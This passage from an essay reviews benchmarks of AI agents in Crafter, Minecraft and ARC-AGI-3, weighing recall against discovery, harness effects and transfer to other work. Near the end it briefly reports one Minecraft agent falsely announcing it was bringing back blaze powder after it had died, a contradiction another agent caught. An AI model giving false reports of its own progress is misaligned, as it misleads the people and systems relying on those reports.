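The altered worlds also contradict common sense, so the results don't isolate the effect of knowing Minecraft. Even a person who had never played a video game would expect lava to be dangerous. Scores on individual achievements aren't always comparable between worlds. The skill-library agent collected diamonds more often with altered dependencies than in normal Crafter, because the altered rules let it mine them by hand.

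Each GPT-4 result comes from nine games. *Mars* and *ADAM* both used a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The later *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) agent also plays in the Mars worlds and checks each intended action against the rules it has learned.

### Tests of discovery with newer models

Redstone is a Minecraft material that carries signals, somewhat like electrical wiring. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build redstone circuits that light a set of lamps together or in a given sequence. Larger circuits require more knowledge. For example, a signal fades after 15 blocks, so lighting 64 lamps requires repeaters, which restore the signal but each add a delay.

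An agent could test its circuit up to 50 times per task. In a second condition, it received hints about what to investigate, such as the direction in which signals flow, but not the answers. In a third, it could also send questions to a "scientist" agent that ran controlled experiments:

| Model | Alone | With hints | With hints and scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
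| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |

Hints roughly doubled the success rates. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models often failed to identify what they needed to find out. But the experiment used Minecraft's normal rules, so a hint about signals could also prompt a model to recall training data. The results therefore can't separate discovery from recall. Zhou and colleagues plan to randomise the rules in future.

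Asking an agent to predict events is a direct test of what it has learned about the rules. *One Life to Learn* (2025) uses more than 40 prepared scenes in Crafter, many of them in pairs. In one pair, the player has the materials for a stone pickaxe in the first scene but is missing something in the second. A correct set of rules has to predict both the success and the failure. The scenes use Crafter's own rules, though, so prior knowledge of the game can still help.

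*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) replaces the names of objects with random letters in every game, so a model can't guess what an object does from its name. The player has to open nine to eleven locked doors in a limited number of actions (47 for ten doors). Searching a door produces a random key and a fragment, and combining the right two kinds of fragment makes a machine that can produce the key to any door.

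Larger models generally won more often. But Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, because it was less likely to combine the right fragments once it had them. In a second test, on long division, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model found the one useful tool in 2% of cases, compared with 29% for a two-billion-parameter version. The large model still solved 88% of the problems, mostly by doing the division itself, while the small model solved 46%. When told in the prompt that one tool could solve the problem, the large model found it in 60% of cases.

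A low rate of tool discovery can therefore reflect a choice rather than an inability. This matters less on the route to a diamond, where a player who mines everything has no slower alternative to the pickaxes. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues' point about Voyager is more relevant. Voyager's GPT-4 already knew that zombies drop rotten flesh, so it could seek out a zombie, whereas a new player would first have to discover the connection.

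### Do Minecraft agents learn from experience?

An agent that started with little knowledge of the game could still do well if it learned as it played. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether Minecraft agents learn this way in *MC-EvoBench*. Improvement doesn't necessarily show learning, because an agent may do better on a second task only because it still has its tools or is standing near a tree.

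They therefore let an agent practise, then reset the world and its inventory. It could keep only its stored experience, such as written memories or saved skills. They compared four conditions:

- no earlier experience
- experience of a related task
- experience of an unrelated task
- experience of related tasks in shuffled order.

The agent had the same number of practice steps in the last three conditions. The second task was to craft something from a different kind of wood, or to make a different wooden or stone tool. Each condition had five runs. The counts below follow from the published averages:

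| Second task | Stages in five runs | No experience | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different wood | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Wooden tool | 25 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Stone tool | 40 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Song and colleagues found no clear evidence that related experience increased the number of completed stages. They compared it with the average of the unrelated and shuffled conditions, and every 95% interval for the difference included zero. The small advantage for different wood came from a single run.

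This is weak evidence that the agents can't learn, because they could barely play. Each stage had a limit of 450 steps, or 22.5 seconds at one step per tick. In separate tests without practice, the three most successful set-ups made planks in 20 to 23 of 42 attempts, sticks in at most 14, and a crafting table in at most two. Without a table, an agent can't use what it has learned about stone tools to improve its result.

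The full catalogue has 80 tasks and 19 chains of dependent tasks. Most of the agents tested on the 12 main chains date from 2024 or earlier, including STEVE-1, JARVIS-1, Optimus-1 and versions of Baker and colleagues' policy. JARVIS-1 completed 7.5% of stages with its controller alone and between 1.5% and 2.8% with a language model as planner. Optimus-3, from 2025, completed 1.5%, the same as an agent that did nothing. Song and colleagues accept that stronger agents might benefit from experience. Their controls would be more informative with an agent that usually reaches iron.

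### Games with unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The games don't rely on specialised knowledge, so an agent can't succeed by remembering a guide.

GPT-6 Astra does well at them, but its score depends heavily on the harness. In the standard harness, the model has to write notes on anything it wants to keep. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on games that aren't public:

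| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the maximum setting, changing the harness raises the score by 36 percentage points. The standard harness is for comparing models under the same simple conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, so neither score is the model's "true" ability.

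On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter also used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. This is good evidence that a current model can infer new rules efficiently, so GPT-4's results in *Mars* don't establish that GPT-6 Astra's 76.8% progress in Crafter is mostly recall. But ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and limited in scope, with no monsters or long searches underground. Only testing GPT-6 Astra in Crafter with altered rules would show how much of the 76.8% depends on knowing the game.

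More elaborate harnesses don't always add much. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested coding agents on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. All the agents kept their files and conversation throughout a game. Some also had to write a working simulation of the game, and one version had to check its simulation against past observations. That version scored highest in the main study, but switching to a stronger model or allowing more reasoning often mattered more than these requirements.

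A newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, completed every public level at its highest setting with only a written description of the rules, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. However, the model is newer than the games, so it may have seen material about them in training, which designers can prevent only by keeping the games private.

### Does progress predict success at other long tasks?

Crafter and Minecraft could be useful tests of general ability even if knowledge of the games helps, as long as models that do well in them also do well elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Opus 5 both in Crafter and on Cao and colleagues' navigation tasks in Minecraft. This is weak evidence, because two models would rank in the same order on two unrelated tests half the time, and the two games are similar.

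A comparison of many models could also mislead, because newer models are better at most things and scores on almost any two benchmarks would rise together between 2024 and 2026. Researchers would need to compare models of similar general ability and see whether those with better Crafter results also did better on, say, long software projects. BALROG's overall score isn't a suitable measure of general ability here, because Paglieri and colleagues include Crafter in the average.

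Any relationship between Crafter scores and general ability would apply only to models that haven't trained specifically for the game. ZeroHero's small Crafter agent beats GPT-6 Astra at the game but can't do anything else. If developers began training general models on Crafter, we might likewise learn nothing about their other abilities from a higher score.

SIMA 2 performed better in Minecraft than its predecessor, although it had not trained on Minecraft. It had trained on other three-dimensional games with similar controls. This is evidence that skills transfer between games, but showing broader transfer would require tests outside games.

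Faldor and colleagues make a more ambitious claim for Minecraft, writing that complex software and business tasks demand "the same long-horizon coding and multi-agent coordination" as the dragon run. The way the agents worked supports the comparison. They used their ordinary software tools and wrote 42 helper functions that stayed available between programs. One of these, a counter that made leftover code stop itself, appears in 1,519 programs. The agents also checked each other's reports. One agent burned to death and announced a second later that it was bringing back twelve portions of blaze powder. Another pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

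These similarities make transfer plausible, but one team playing one game can't show that success in Minecraft predicts success in software work. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same tools and comparing their results on the dragon task and on software projects of similar length.

The two kinds of work also differ in ways that could weaken the relationship. Minecraft has a fixed goal and plentiful guides, and the game shows when a player has won, whereas software teams often have to find out what a customer wants and decide for themselves whether the result is good enough. Mistakes are also easy to recover from in Minecraft, where a dead player soon returns, and the Gemini team could win after 605 deaths. A company whose agents delete its data or send money to the wrong account may not be able to undo the damage, so persistence after failure helps much less.
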